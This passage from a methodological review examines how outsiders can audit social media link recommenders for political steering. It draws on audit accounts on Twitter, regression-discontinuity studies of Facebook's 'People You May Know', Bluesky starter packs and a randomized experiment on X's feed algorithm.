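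√(n/(ε₂⁴δU)) + nε₁²/ε₂⁴ + nε₁/ε₂² + n^(2/3)/(Uε₂^(4/3))

where n is the number of kinds of content, U the number of users and δ the acceptable probability of error. Adding users shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle two, which come from tolerating some deviation. Halving ε₂, so as to detect a deflection half as large, multiplies the second term by 16. The feeds must also run long enough for every kind of content to appear this often. If one kind makes up a thousandth of the feed, each observation of it takes about 1,000 items on average. The constants are unspecified, so the bound shows how the need for data grows but not how many posts an auditor should collect.

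If some kind of content has appeared too rarely, the procedure reports a violation, so an auditor who stops early may accuse an innocent platform. The proof that the test detects real violations also has a gap. The procedure averages over users for each kind of content, and the proof assumes that a high V shows up in at least one of these averages. Suppose the platform alters what follows left-wing posts for half of its users and what follows right-wing posts for the other half, each by 0.4. V is then 0.4, but each average is 0.2. A platform that tailored its steering to each user could therefore escape detection.

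### Average users and exceptional ones

Huleihel and Refael average over users instead of using the most gullible user, as Cen and Shah do, because they think that user may be unrealistically gullible and cause too many false alarms. But they concede that an average lets a platform concentrate its steering on a small group, such as the voters most likely to tip an election.

This weakness is worse for links, because the most effective suggestions go to a few central users. In Amelkin and Singh's tests, at most 60 links were enough to undo an attack on a Facebook network of 4,039 people. If 60 of those people received suggestions that had nothing in common with the reference, each would score the maximum of 2, but V would be only 120/4,039, or about 0.03. Weighting users by their influence would help, but the auditor would then need to know the network.

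The method's kinds of content would also have to become kinds of account, such as supporters of each party, because no user will ever see all of a platform's millions of accounts. It relies on the probabilities staying fixed during the test, but accepting a suggestion changes a user's contacts and therefore later suggestions. Even for posts, Huleihel and Refael have not yet tried the method on real social media content, and they infer the effect on beliefs from the difference between feeds, without measuring beliefs.

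### Recommendations as a network

In *The topological face of recommendation*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2017) come closer to testing links, though their links connect videos. They started from one YouTube video and collected the 19 videos recommended beside it, then the recommendations beside each of those, and so on for four steps. This gave them a network in which each recommendation is a link.

One test assumes that an ordinary recommender mostly links similar items, forming clusters, and that a link added for some other reason is more likely to be a shortcut between clusters. The test therefore ranks links by betweenness, which is high when many of the shortest paths through the network use the link. To check the ranking, the researchers treated YouTube's "Recommended for you" links, about a fifth of the total, as the biased ones. The top eighth of the ranking contained nearly half of them,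 about four times as many as in a random ranking.

The method has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, and YouTube's label marked personalized suggestions, which don't necessarily steer opinions. An auditor could collect suggested accounts the same way, moving from profile to profile. But a recommender designed to introduce people to new communities would also create shortcuts, and one that steered users by suggesting friends of friends would create few.

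*Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (2017) found that recommended links between people differ from those users form by themselves. The median Jaccard index of shared contacts was four times as high for recommended links. Given one link of each type, a classifier correctly identified the recommended one about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that a recommender affects the network's structure, but the comparison doesn't involve opinions.

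### Suggestions to the same account

All these tests become unreliable if the auditor overestimates how much independent data there is. Suppose that 30% of suggestions cross party lines under the baseline recommender, and an audit of 400 suggestions finds that 36% do. If the suggestions are independent, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/400) = 0.023. The difference is then 0.06/0.023 = 2.6 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

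But suppose the 400 suggestions went to 20 audit accounts, with 20 suggestions each. Suggestions to one account tend to resemble one another because they come from the same contacts and history. If the correlation between two suggestions to the same account is 0.2, the variance is larger than it would be with independent data by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The 400 suggestions then carry as much information as about 83 independent ones (400/4.8). The standard error rises to 0.050 and z falls to 1.2. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time, so the audit provides very little evidence of steering.

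Collecting more suggestions from the same accounts hardly helps:

| Accounts | Suggestions per account | Total | Design effect | Equivalent independent suggestions | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 4.8 | 83 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 40.8 | 98 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 4.8 | 417 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.6 |

With 20 accounts and this correlation, no number of suggestions can provide more information than 100 independent ones. Accounts can also resemble each other. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, the audit of X's feed, each group of 80 accounts shared one AI-controlled personality. The study therefore calculated the uncertainty in its comparison of the two feeds by resampling whole personalities rather than single posts.

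### Choosing the baseline

The example treats the 30% as known exactly. If the auditor had to estimate it from another 20 accounts with 20 suggestions each, z would fall again, to about 0.8.

The auditor also has to decide which recommender the 30% baseline should come from. Links that users form without a suggestion could supply it, but earlier suggestions may have influenced them. Simulations could also supply it, but *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) criticizes the usual ones for assuming that nothing in the network changes except the recommended links. It instead compares recommendations with a network that keeps growing naturally. This matters in a long audit because the baseline share of cross-party links might have drifted from 30% to 33% on its own.

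An outsider may not have the recommendations, only a record of what users did afterwards. *Why am I seeing this?* (2025) handles this case by comparing how well different hypothetical recommenders explain users' interactions. For links, an auditor could test whether a friend-of-friend recommender or one that favours a party better explains who followed whom. But the party-favouring recommender could fit better even if the platform favoured no party, because users may themselves prefer to follow like-minded people.

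Huleihel and Refael note that there is more than one fair way to select content, and propose that future tests compare a platform with a set of references. An auditor could then raise an alarm only if the platform is far from all of them. This would reduce false alarms but make steering easier to hide, since a platform could choose whichever acceptable recommender favoured its side. The auditor should choose the reference or references before seeing the results, because otherwise it is too easy to find one that makes the platform look guilty.

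### Repeated tests and false alarms

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a platform that isn't steering users, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The audit of X ran 18 tests of whether a user's apparent age, gender or location affected six features of the feed. Two tests had p-values below 0.05 (0.024 and 0.031), and chance alone would produce about one such result.

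The study then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/18, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. The first two cutoffs are 0.0028 and 0.0056, so neither result survived. When the study looked at each personality separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, against about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests confirmed that some of these effects were real. They had largely cancelled out in the pooled results because they went in different directions. Splitting users into groups can reveal effects that cancel out in an average, but it also multiplies the number of tests.

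Looking at the data repeatedly causes the same problem. If an auditor recalculates an ordinary p-value after every new observation and stops once it is below 0.05, even a platform that isn't steering anyone is certain to fail eventually. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues avoid this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) by using e-processes, which work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on each observation at odds that would not make money on average if the null were true. Reaching 20 units is strong evidence against the null, because the probability of ever reaching it under the null is at most 1/20, however often the auditor looks.

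Their work concerns AI systems in general, but the cross-party example shows how it could apply to links. An auditor who suspects that 36% of suggestions are cross-party, rather than 30%, multiplies the money by 0.36/0.30 = 1.2 after each cross-party suggestion and by 0.64/0.70 = 0.914 after each of the others. After 144 cross-party suggestions and 256 others, the auditor has about 27 times the starting money and can report a difference. This again assumes that the suggestions are independent. If they were correlated, the odds would be wrong, and the auditor would have to bet on the results of whole accounts.

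Passing an audit proves less than failing one. Zhou and colleagues separate the hypothesis that a system has no serious failures from the hypothesis that a particular auditor's strategy will find one. Rejecting the second hypothesis means only that this auditor's search has failed. It supports the conclusion that the system has no serious failures only if the strategy would eventually find any that exist.

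An alarm is also weaker evidence if steering is rare. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 political issues, and the platform is steering on ten of them. A test that catches 80% of real cases and has a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about eight correct alarms and 50 false ones. A first alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to collect new data than as proof of steering. A platform may also behave differently when it knows it is being audited.

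### A test for suggested links

No published test appears to examine friend or follow suggestions for steering, but existing work suggests what one could look like. The null hypothesis would be that the platform chose among its candidates without regard to their effect on opinion. For each suggestion, the auditor would calculate how far each candidate link the platform had considered would move the consensus value. The test statistic would be the total effect of the links the platform suggested. The auditor would compare it with the totals from many simulated lists, each chosen by the baseline recommender from the same candidates.

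In the ring of six under the DeGroot model, a recommender that picks friends of friends at random raises the consensus value two-thirds of the time. The probability that it raises the value in all of eight separate rings is (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%. Eight rises out of eight would therefore be just enough to reject the null hypothesis that it picks at random, at the 5% level.

On a real platform, the simulated lists would also have to favour candidates whom users are likely to accept, as ordinary recommenders do. If one party's supporters are more willing to accept friend requests, a recommender that maximizes acceptances will help that party even if it ignores users' opinions. Without this adjustment, an auditor would mistake the pursuit of engagement for targeted steering. The auditor would therefore need the platform's candidate lists and acceptance predictions, as well as estimates of users' opinions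 and influence. Outsiders can record the suggestions shown on screen, but not the candidates the platform passed over.

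## Audit accounts and before-and-after records on real platforms

Outsiders can learn a good deal about how a platform's link recommender affects a live network, even without seeing its candidate lists. They can open accounts, accept whatever the platform suggests and see whom the accounts end up following. They can also find a record of users' links that spans the launch of a recommender, and check whether the network began to grow differently on that date. Researchers have used both methods, mainly on Twitter and Facebook, and found large effects on networks.

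### Twenty accounts in five Senate races

The most detailed audit of follow suggestions took place on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, describe it as the first to test "Who to Follow" on the live platform instead of in a simulation. For each of five close Senate races, they created four audit accounts. Two began by following the Democratic candidate and two by following the Republican. The candidate an account followed first was its seed.

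One account in each pair then used the recommender to choose whom to follow. Twice a day it followed everyone in the "Who to Follow" box except paid promotions, refreshed the page and did the same again, which usually added four to six accounts. The other account ignored the recommender. Twice a day, a script took the 200 latest tweets from the people that account already followed, identified whom they had retweeted, and picked six of those users at random to follow, favouring the ones who appeared most often. All the audit accounts had blank profiles and never posted, liked or retweeted anything, so Twitter had little information about them except whom they followed.

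Duskin and colleagues also sampled 100 recent followers of each candidate to learn what ordinary users' networks looked like. Some of these accounts closed or went private, leaving 928. Each audit account stopped following new people once it followed as many as the typical real follower of its seed did, which took three to eight weeks.

To measure the politics of these networks, they labelled the accounts that the audit accounts and real users followed. They first used about 217 million election tweets to identify 6,721 influential users, divided into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. An account got a camp's label if at least 80% of its election-related retweets went to that camp, and otherwise counted as neutral. The table shows the average share of followed accounts that leaned the same way as the seed.

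| How the network grew | Democratic seed: share leaning left | Republican seed: share leaning right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 40.5% | 19.6% |
| Retweets | 51.2% | 78.9% |
| Real followers | 46.7% | 42.5% |

For both parties, the recommender produced the lowest share of like-minded accounts and retweets produced the highest. The difference was 59 percentage points for accounts that started with a Republican candidate and 11 for those that started with a Democratic one. Two of the accounts that started with a Republican and accepted Twitter's suggestions eventually followed more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts.

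Republican-seeded accounts that used the recommender were also less likely to see false or misleading stories about the election. In election week, such stories made up 0.21% of tweets by the people these accounts followed, compared with 0.74% for the retweet accounts and 0.62% for real followers. For Democratic-seeded accounts, the share was similar under both growth methods, at 0.076% with the recommender and 0.065% with retweets.

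### Dense but mixed networks

The networks the recommender built looked structurally like echo chambers. About 18% of all possible follow links among the recommended accounts existed, compared with 7% in the Democratic retweet network and 13% in the Republican one. Recommended accounts also followed each other back more often. An auditor who measured only how tightly knit the networks were would have concluded that the recommender was isolating users, while one who looked only at party labels would have concluded the opposite.

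In the simulations by Santos and colleagues, tight communities like these could maintain different opinions. The ones in this audit were not politically uniform.

They may not have been politically diverse either. An account that never retweets about politics gets the same neutral label as one that retweets both sides equally, so a network of apolitical accounts would look very mixed. Duskin and colleagues also report the E-I index, which is the number of external ties minus internal ties, divided by the total. They interpret its high values under the recommender as a sign of more cross-party links. But the index of 0.61 in the Republican recommender group matches a calculation that counts the 19.6% of right-leaning accounts as internal and all others, including neutral accounts, as external (0.804 − 0.196). The other groups' figures fit the same calculation, except for the Democratic recommender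 group, where Twitter had suspended one of the five accounts. The index therefore adds no information to the shares, and it doesn't show how many of the recommended accounts belonged to the other party.

Duskin and colleagues describe the recommended networks as both more diverse and less politically focused. The effect on a Republican voter's opinions could depend heavily on whether the new contacts argue for the Democrats or post about football.

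### How much four or five accounts can establish

Twitter suspended one account, which left four accounts in the Democratic recommender group and five in each of the other groups. Each account followed hundreds of people, but these follows were not independent observations, because the first few shaped the later suggestions.

The matched pairs allow a simple test because both accounts in a pair began with the same candidate. If the growth method had no effect, either account would be equally likely to score higher on any measure, and the probability that the retweet account would score higher in all five Republican pairs would be 1/32, or about 3%. This happened with potential exposure to misleading election stories, which was above the median real follower's for all five retweet accounts and below it for all five recommender accounts. There are only four complete Democratic pairs, so even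 if the retweet account scored higher in every one, the probability would be 1/16, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. A test that used the sizes of the differences could be more sensitive, but it would need extra assumptions about how such accounts vary.

Results probably vary a lot between audit accounts. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021), by Wen Chen and colleagues, used "drifters", automated accounts that each started with one friend on Twitter and then chose further accounts partly by chance. According to a summary by Duskin and colleagues, the first friend affected how dense and how politically uniform a drifter's network became, but Chen and colleagues found no consistent political bias in the chronological feed. Duskin and colleagues modelled their retweet rule on the drifters. They suspect that early chance choices explain some of their own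 odder results, including two Democratic-seeded accounts that ended up following few left-leaning people.

The large Republican difference is hard to attribute to chance, but the Democratic one could easily be due to it. Both differences also depend on the baseline. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of visibility on Twitter, calls the retweet condition "user preferences", but it was a mechanical rule that no real person follows. Actual followers of Republican candidates had networks in which 42.5% of accounts leaned right, far below the 78.9% that the rule produced. Compared with these real users, the recommender lowered the like-minded share by 23 points instead of 59. Even this baseline wasn't free of recommendations, because real users had been seeing "Who to Follow" for years.

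### Design or by-product

If an auditor repeated the experiment with 5,000 accounts and got the same averages, they would know very precisely what the recommender did to new accounts like these, but not why. Duskin and colleagues say that the diversity could be a deliberate choice or an artifact of an algorithm that Twitter optimized for something else.

A preference for popular accounts is one plausible cause. The typical account that the recommender suggested to Republican-seeded accounts had about 232,000 followers, eight times as many as the typical account in the retweet networks. For Democratic seeds, the typical suggested account had about 396,000, or 18 times as many. If most of Twitter's popular accounts were apolitical or left-leaning, a recommender that favoured popular accounts would dilute a Republican's network more than a Democrat's without any instruction about politics. A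 platform could also produce the same figures by deliberately moderating Republicans. A third possibility is that an account with one follow and a blank profile gives the recommender too little information to find like-minded people.

An auditor could help separate these explanations by creating some accounts that first follow a gardener or a football club. If the platform recommended the same celebrities to these accounts as to the politicians' followers, popularity would be the better explanation. It would not be if the platform recommended many Democrats only to the Republican-seeded accounts, but that result could still come from a model that had learned what such users click on. In Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet's tests on Twitter users placed in an ideological space, ordinary recommenders could increase or decrease polarization, so the direction of the effect is weak evidence of whether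 anybody chose it.

The audit also overlapped with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, when some of the accounts were still growing. Duskin and colleagues believe their data predate the main upheaval in Twitter's algorithms. They could not repeat the study later because Twitter restricted the data access it relied on.

### From follows to feeds

In a second paper, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), Duskin and colleagues used the same accounts to study how links affect what users see. They recorded the first 50 tweets in each account's algorithmic and chronological feeds twice a day from November 2 to November 25, 2022. They had complete data for 18 of the 20 accounts, and scored each tweet's author from −1 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning).

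Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved the average author in the audit accounts' feeds 0.12 to the right. Following a right-leaning instead of a left-leaning network moved the average by 1.54, about 13 times as much. The accounts did nothing except follow people, so their own clicks could not have caused this difference. This is good evidence that a recommender can change what users see by changing whom they follow, perhaps by more than the feed ranker does.

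The link recommender and the algorithmic feed can also work against each other. The recommender led Republican-seeded accounts towards people who shared fewer misleading election stories. But for accounts whose networks leaned right, the feed doubled the share of sessions containing at least one election rumour, from 14% to 28%. An auditor who tested only one system could misjudge their combined effect.

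### Newer audits mostly record posts

No known audit from 2025 or 2026 has examined follow suggestions on X, TikTok, Instagram, Threads or Bluesky at the scale of the 2022 audit. Researchers have since run larger audits, but these examined feeds. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 accounts on X for six weeks during the 2024 US presidential campaign to see which posts the platform showed from people the accounts didn't follow. They note that earlier audits of X had often used fewer than ten accounts. The Finnish innovation fund Sitra commissioned an audit with 24 accounts on Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania, in which researchers coded 1,719 political posts by hand.

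Feed audits often keep the follow list fixed. Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, created two accounts that followed the same German politicians and saved the first 35 posts in their feeds every half hour for four weeks. X showed them more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Since the follow list didn't change, new links could not have caused any change during the audit. An audit of link recommendations has to let the follow list grow while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

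Evidence on newer follow suggestions is mostly anecdotal. In October 2024, reporters created accounts on X with only nonpolitical interests for the Wall Street Journal's *X algorithm feeds users political content whether they want it or not*. X often suggested Elon Musk as the first person to follow. Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump, but he also had the most followers on X, so a popularity ranking would have made the same suggestion. The reporters could not determine why X recommended any particular content.

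A campaigner's test provides even weaker evidence. In *X Is Promoting Far-Right Extremism to Young Users!*, Jonas (2025) describes one new account, set up as a 17-year-old from Frankfurt, that was repeatedly shown far-right profiles near the top of "Who to Follow". A single account can document that a platform made a suggestion, but it can't show whether X made the same suggestions to everybody, to new German users or only to that account. Adding a matched account set up as a 60-year-old, or with a different city, would have taken little effort and made the test much more informative.

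### The day "People You May Know" appeared

Audit accounts accept suggestions mechanically, so they can't show how much a recommender changes the links of real people. Outsiders can study that by comparing links from before and after a platform introduced its recommender. Malik and Pfeffer did this in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (2016), using data on friendships among Facebook users in the New Orleans area. Facebook launched "People You May Know" on March 26, 2008, in the middle of the period the data cover.

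Comparing average activity before and after a launch would overstate the recommender's effect on a growing site. Suppose users add 200 links a day at first, and the number rises by one each day until it reaches 300 on launch day. It then jumps to 500 and goes on rising by one a day. The average is 250 over the 100 days before the launch and 550 over the 100 days after it, a difference of 300. But the recommender added only 200 links a day, and the other 100 came from ordinary growth.

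Regression discontinuity avoids this by comparing the two trends at the moment of the launch. In its simplest form, it fits one line to the days before and another to the days after:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂D + β₃xD + ε

Here y is the number of new links on a given day, x is the number of days since the launch (negative before it), and D is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the first line's value at the launch, and β₁ is its slope. β₂, the jump at the launch, is the estimated effect, and β₃ is the change in slope. ε is day-to-day noise. In the example, β₂ is 200 and β₃ is zero.

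The estimate is causal only if the old trend would have continued without the launch. β₂ would also include the effect of a school holiday or a site redesign on the same day. Malik and Pfeffer treat the launch date as effectively random, which is reasonable because the feature's timing probably had nothing to do with events in New Orleans.

Real trends are seldom straight, so Malik and Pfeffer used curves. One method fitted a single flexible curve with a break. Another fitted short local lines, giving the most weight to days near the launch. A setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls for more distant days. Before the launch, users had added an average of 314 links a day.

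| Method | Extra links per day | Increase over 314 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curve | 356 | 113% |
| Local lines, bandwidth 25 | 319 | 102% |
| Local lines, bandwidth 50 | 278 | 89% |
| Local lines, bandwidth 75 | 228 | 73% |
| Local lines, bandwidth 100 | 201 | 64% |

Malik and Pfeffer conclude that the feature nearly doubled the rate of new links around the launch. The table suggests more caution about the exact figure, but even the lowest estimate is large. None of the methods fully accounts for the tendency of busy days to follow busy days, so the true uncertainty is greater than the calculated uncertainty.

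### Which friendships it added

The launch also changed the kind of links people formed. Malik and Pfeffer divided the number of new triangles each day by the number of new links. A new friendship completes one triangle for every friend the two people already share, so this ratio is the average number of friends that newly linked people had in common. It was about six before the launch and jumped by 3.85, or nearly 64%, to about ten at the launch.

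That average covers both the links people would have formed anyway and those the recommender added. If ordinary links continued at the old rate and still joined people with six shared friends, the added links must have joined people with roughly 14. This fits a recommender that relies on triadic closure, and a general rise in Facebook's popularity would not easily explain it.

As a check, Malik and Pfeffer repeated the analysis, treating each of the other days in turn as the launch date. The triangle ratio showed a break only on seven consecutive days, from two days before the real launch to four days after it.

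The exact numbers depend on incomplete data. The data collection reached about 52% of users in the New Orleans network, and around 41% of the rows in the file had no date. Malik and Pfeffer assumed that the undated friendships existed from the start. An earlier study of the same data by Zignani and colleagues (2014) also found an upward break on March 26, but the levels differed. Malik and Pfeffer read that study's plot as a rise from about two triangles per link to about four.

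Zignani and colleagues studied link delay, the time between when two people could first have linked (because both were on the site) and when they did. According to Malik and Pfeffer, they found that 60% of the increase in links after the launch came from pairs who had been able to link for more than six months, and 20% from pairs who had been able to for over a year. Since these people had already had plenty of time to find each other, the recommender seems to have created many links that would otherwise have come much later or never.

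The long delays also suggest that part of the jump came from a backlog. In March 2008 many pairs of old acquaintances had not yet linked, and the feature could connect each pair only once. Its effect might have been much smaller a year later, or different once the obvious suggestions had run out. Regression discontinuity can't show whether this happened because it estimates the effect only at the break.

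### Dating a change that nobody announced

Facebook's launch date was public, but companies often change their recommenders without announcing it. Malik and Pfeffer's other case shows that outsiders can sometimes find the date of a change themselves. It concerns the millions of film ratings that Netflix released for a public competition.

Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, noticed that the average rating rose suddenly in early 2004. Koren considered three explanations: better recommendations were leading people to films they liked, Netflix had changed the wording that described each star rating, or new users were more generous. Existing users' ratings also rose, so new users could not explain the change. Better recommendations could explain a gradual rise but not a sudden one, so Koren guessed that the wording had changed.

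Malik and Pfeffer traced the jump in the average rating to about March 12, 2004. They fitted separate curves to the days before and after a possible break, each with a band that should contain 90% of the daily averages. If the two bands did not overlap at that point, it counted as a break. They tested every day in a series of almost 2,200, and only March 10 to 13 qualified. The average rating had jumped by about 0.12 stars, or 3% of the distance between one star and five, from around 3.44.

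They found no public record of a change at that time, and Netflix did not answer their request for information. They could use users' behaviour to date the change to within a few days, but not to determine what Netflix had done. The four-day spread might be noise, or Netflix might have introduced the change gradually.

Malik and Pfeffer had already located the date by looking at a graph before they ran the test. The test produced many false breaks at very small or very large bandwidths, and they reported only the settings that worked well.

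The same approach could reveal an unannounced change to a link recommender. A sudden rise in the average number of friends that newly linked users have in common, or in the proportion of follows that cross party lines, would suggest that the platform had updated something that week. A platform could hide the change by phasing it in over several months, because the method detects jumps and a gradual change would look like an ordinary trend.

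News events confound political data more than they do film ratings. *Elon Musk algorithmically boosted Republican accounts on X* (Werdmuller, 2024) quotes a preprint by Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic that dates a structural shift in engagement on X to around mid-July 2024. The timing fits an algorithm change around Musk's endorsement of Trump on July 13, but it also fits a reaction to the rally shooting that wounded Trump earlier that day. An event of that size could change what people read and share even if the algorithm stayed the same. The Netflix data had no such competing explanation. The shift was also in engagement rather than follows, so it isn't direct evidence about link recommendations.

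### Popular accounts gain most

Outsiders could make another before-and-after comparison when Twitter launched "Who to Follow" in 2010. According to a summary by Duskin and colleagues, *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) found that users of all kinds gained followers, but already popular accounts gained more. The accounts that Twitter suggested in 2022 also had high follower counts, which is consistent with that finding.

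In the DeGroot model, a recommender that makes popular users more popular can shift opinion even if it ignores politics. If those users lean left on some issue, the consensus will tend to move left. A before-and-after study could detect whether followers became more concentrated, but it would also have to measure what the popular users believed to predict which way opinion would move.

Bluesky provides a more recent record of a change in how people find each other. In June 2024 it introduced starter packs, lists of up to 150 accounts that a newcomer can follow with one click. Users compile the lists, so *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) classes them as non-algorithmic recommendations. They are still useful here because Bluesky makes follows public, so an outsider can see how quickly suggested links change a whole network.

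Bluesky doesn't record who used a starter pack. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, inferred it from bursts in which a user followed many accounts at once. They matched each burst to the pack that it most resembled, with a score that simplifies to

score = (accounts in both)² / (accounts in the burst × accounts in the pack)

If someone follows 45 accounts in a burst, all from a pack of 50, the score is 45²/(45 × 50) = 0.9. The median score was 0.75. The method misses people who followed only one or two accounts from a pack, so it probably undercounts.

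By the end of 2024, starter packs had created about 309 million follows, or 20% of all follows on Bluesky, and 94% of those follows still existed. At their peak, starter packs accounted for 43% of a day's new follows. One pack of "pro-democracy accounts" produced seven million follows. Suggested links can therefore reshape a young network within months, particularly when users can accept them in bulk.

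Balduf and colleagues then estimated what an account gained from being in a pack. They used propensity score matching, estimating each account's chance of being in a pack from traits such as its age, followers and posts, then comparing accounts in packs with accounts outside them that had similar chances. After four weeks, the accounts in packs had received 85% more new followers than their matches.

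Fame outside Bluesky could explain some of this gain. A well-known journalist who has just left X may have few followers and posts on Bluesky, and therefore be matched with an unknown newcomer. People are more likely to put the journalist in a pack, and also more likely to follow the journalist without one. Balduf and colleagues calculate that their conclusion would hold even if a hidden factor tripled the odds of being included in a pack, but fame could plausibly more than triple them. Accounts that later appeared in many packs were already more popular before the packs existed.

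They also compared the network with and without the starter-pack follows. Removing those follows cut the average number of accounts that a user followed from 62 to 50, but the largest group in which everyone can reach everyone else through follows hardly shrank. Balduf and colleagues interpret this as a sign that starter packs strengthen existing communities instead of connecting separate ones. That may be right, but their measure can't show it, because one path in each direction is enough to keep two communities in the same group. The group could remain intact even if the packs had created most of the links between the two communities. Deleting the follows also doesn't recreate a Bluesky without starter packs, where people would have found some of the same accounts on their own.

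### Combining the two designs

Audit accounts can test a recommender at any time and record every suggestion, including ones a real user would ignore. They are too few to change the network around them, so they can't show how one person's new links affect other people's links. Before-and-after records cover real users and include these effects, but they are useful only if the change was sudden enough to stand out, and they usually omit suggestions users declined.

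Audit accounts and before-and-after records would be more convincing together. Suppose a platform's public follow records showed that the share of new follows going to one party's supporters had jumped from 40% to 50% in one week. A big news story could explain that. If audit accounts with unchanged follow lists and no activity had also begun to receive more suggestions to follow that party's supporters that week, the recommender would become a more likely cause, though not the only possible one, because a recommender that learns from users would also react to the news. The audit accounts would have to be running before the change, since nobody can recover the old suggestions later.

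Bluesky would be the easiest place to assemble the follow records. The dataset used in *Finding Common Ground* (2026) contains 846 million timestamped follows among about two million accounts, as well as users' public posts. *A Blue Start* (2025), which describes the dataset, lists the effect of starter packs on follows as a question for future work.

Neither method measures opinion. Duskin and colleagues' audit accounts had no opinions to change, and their party labels describe the people they followed. The Facebook data contain friendships but nothing about politics. An analyst cannot just convert a change in links into a change in opinions, because the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models would give different answers. Researchers could use public posts, like those on Bluesky, to estimate users' opinions before and after a change, but inferring beliefs from posts introduces errors. Surveying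 the same users before and after would be more direct, but researchers would have to start before they knew that a change was coming.

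## Randomized experiments with users

Audits and before-and-after records don't establish whether changes in users' networks affect their opinions. The most direct way to find out is to randomly assign users to different recommenders and later ask them what they think. In a large experiment, random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, and the same events then happen during the experiment for both. If their opinions later differ by too much to be explained by chance, the recommender is probably the cause.

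No published randomized experiment appears to have tested whether a platform's own friend or follow suggestions change users' opinions. Several experiments have tested some of the steps by which suggestions could affect opinions, and the most informative one studied the feed on X.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid US users of X to use only one of its two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The "Following" feed showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order, while the algorithmic "For you" feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. The polling company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month, and each was randomly assigned to one of the feeds with equal probability. In all, 4,965 people completed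 the final survey.

About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one, so the study amounts to two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 had to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed as they were. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 had to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

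Switching the algorithm on moved users' views on policy and current news, measured by a combined index, 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If views follow a bell curve, this would move a typical user to about the 55th percentile of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on any of these measures.

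| Starting feed | Assigned feed | Thinks Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Conservative accounts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

On the two opinion questions, the group that started and stayed on the chronological feed differed from the other three groups, which had similar results. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm has an effect that persists after people switch it off.

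The switching-off experiment was three times as large as the other, so a lack of data does not explain its null result. The combined index moved 0.017 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.453), which implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal of the first effect would have been −0.12, well outside that range.

About 85% of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Around 22% dropped out between the surveys, at nearly the same rate for both feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues found that the dropouts did not account for their results. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

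### How follows could outlast the feed

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts from political activists and a much smaller share from news outlets. Users who switched the algorithm on ended up following more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets.

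Suppose someone on the chronological feed follows 100 accounts, eight of them conservative. After the algorithm is switched on, it shows this person posts by conservative activists, and the person follows four of the activists. Switching the algorithm off removes posts by accounts the person doesn't follow, but the person still follows the four activists. A long-time user of the algorithmic feed probably followed such accounts years ago, so many of the same accounts would stay in their feed after the algorithm was switched off.

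The chronological feeds provide some direct evidence that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had not (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment. A chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so ranking alone could not have produced the difference. The data come from a browser extension that only 599 participants ran at the end. If they were divided like the full sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

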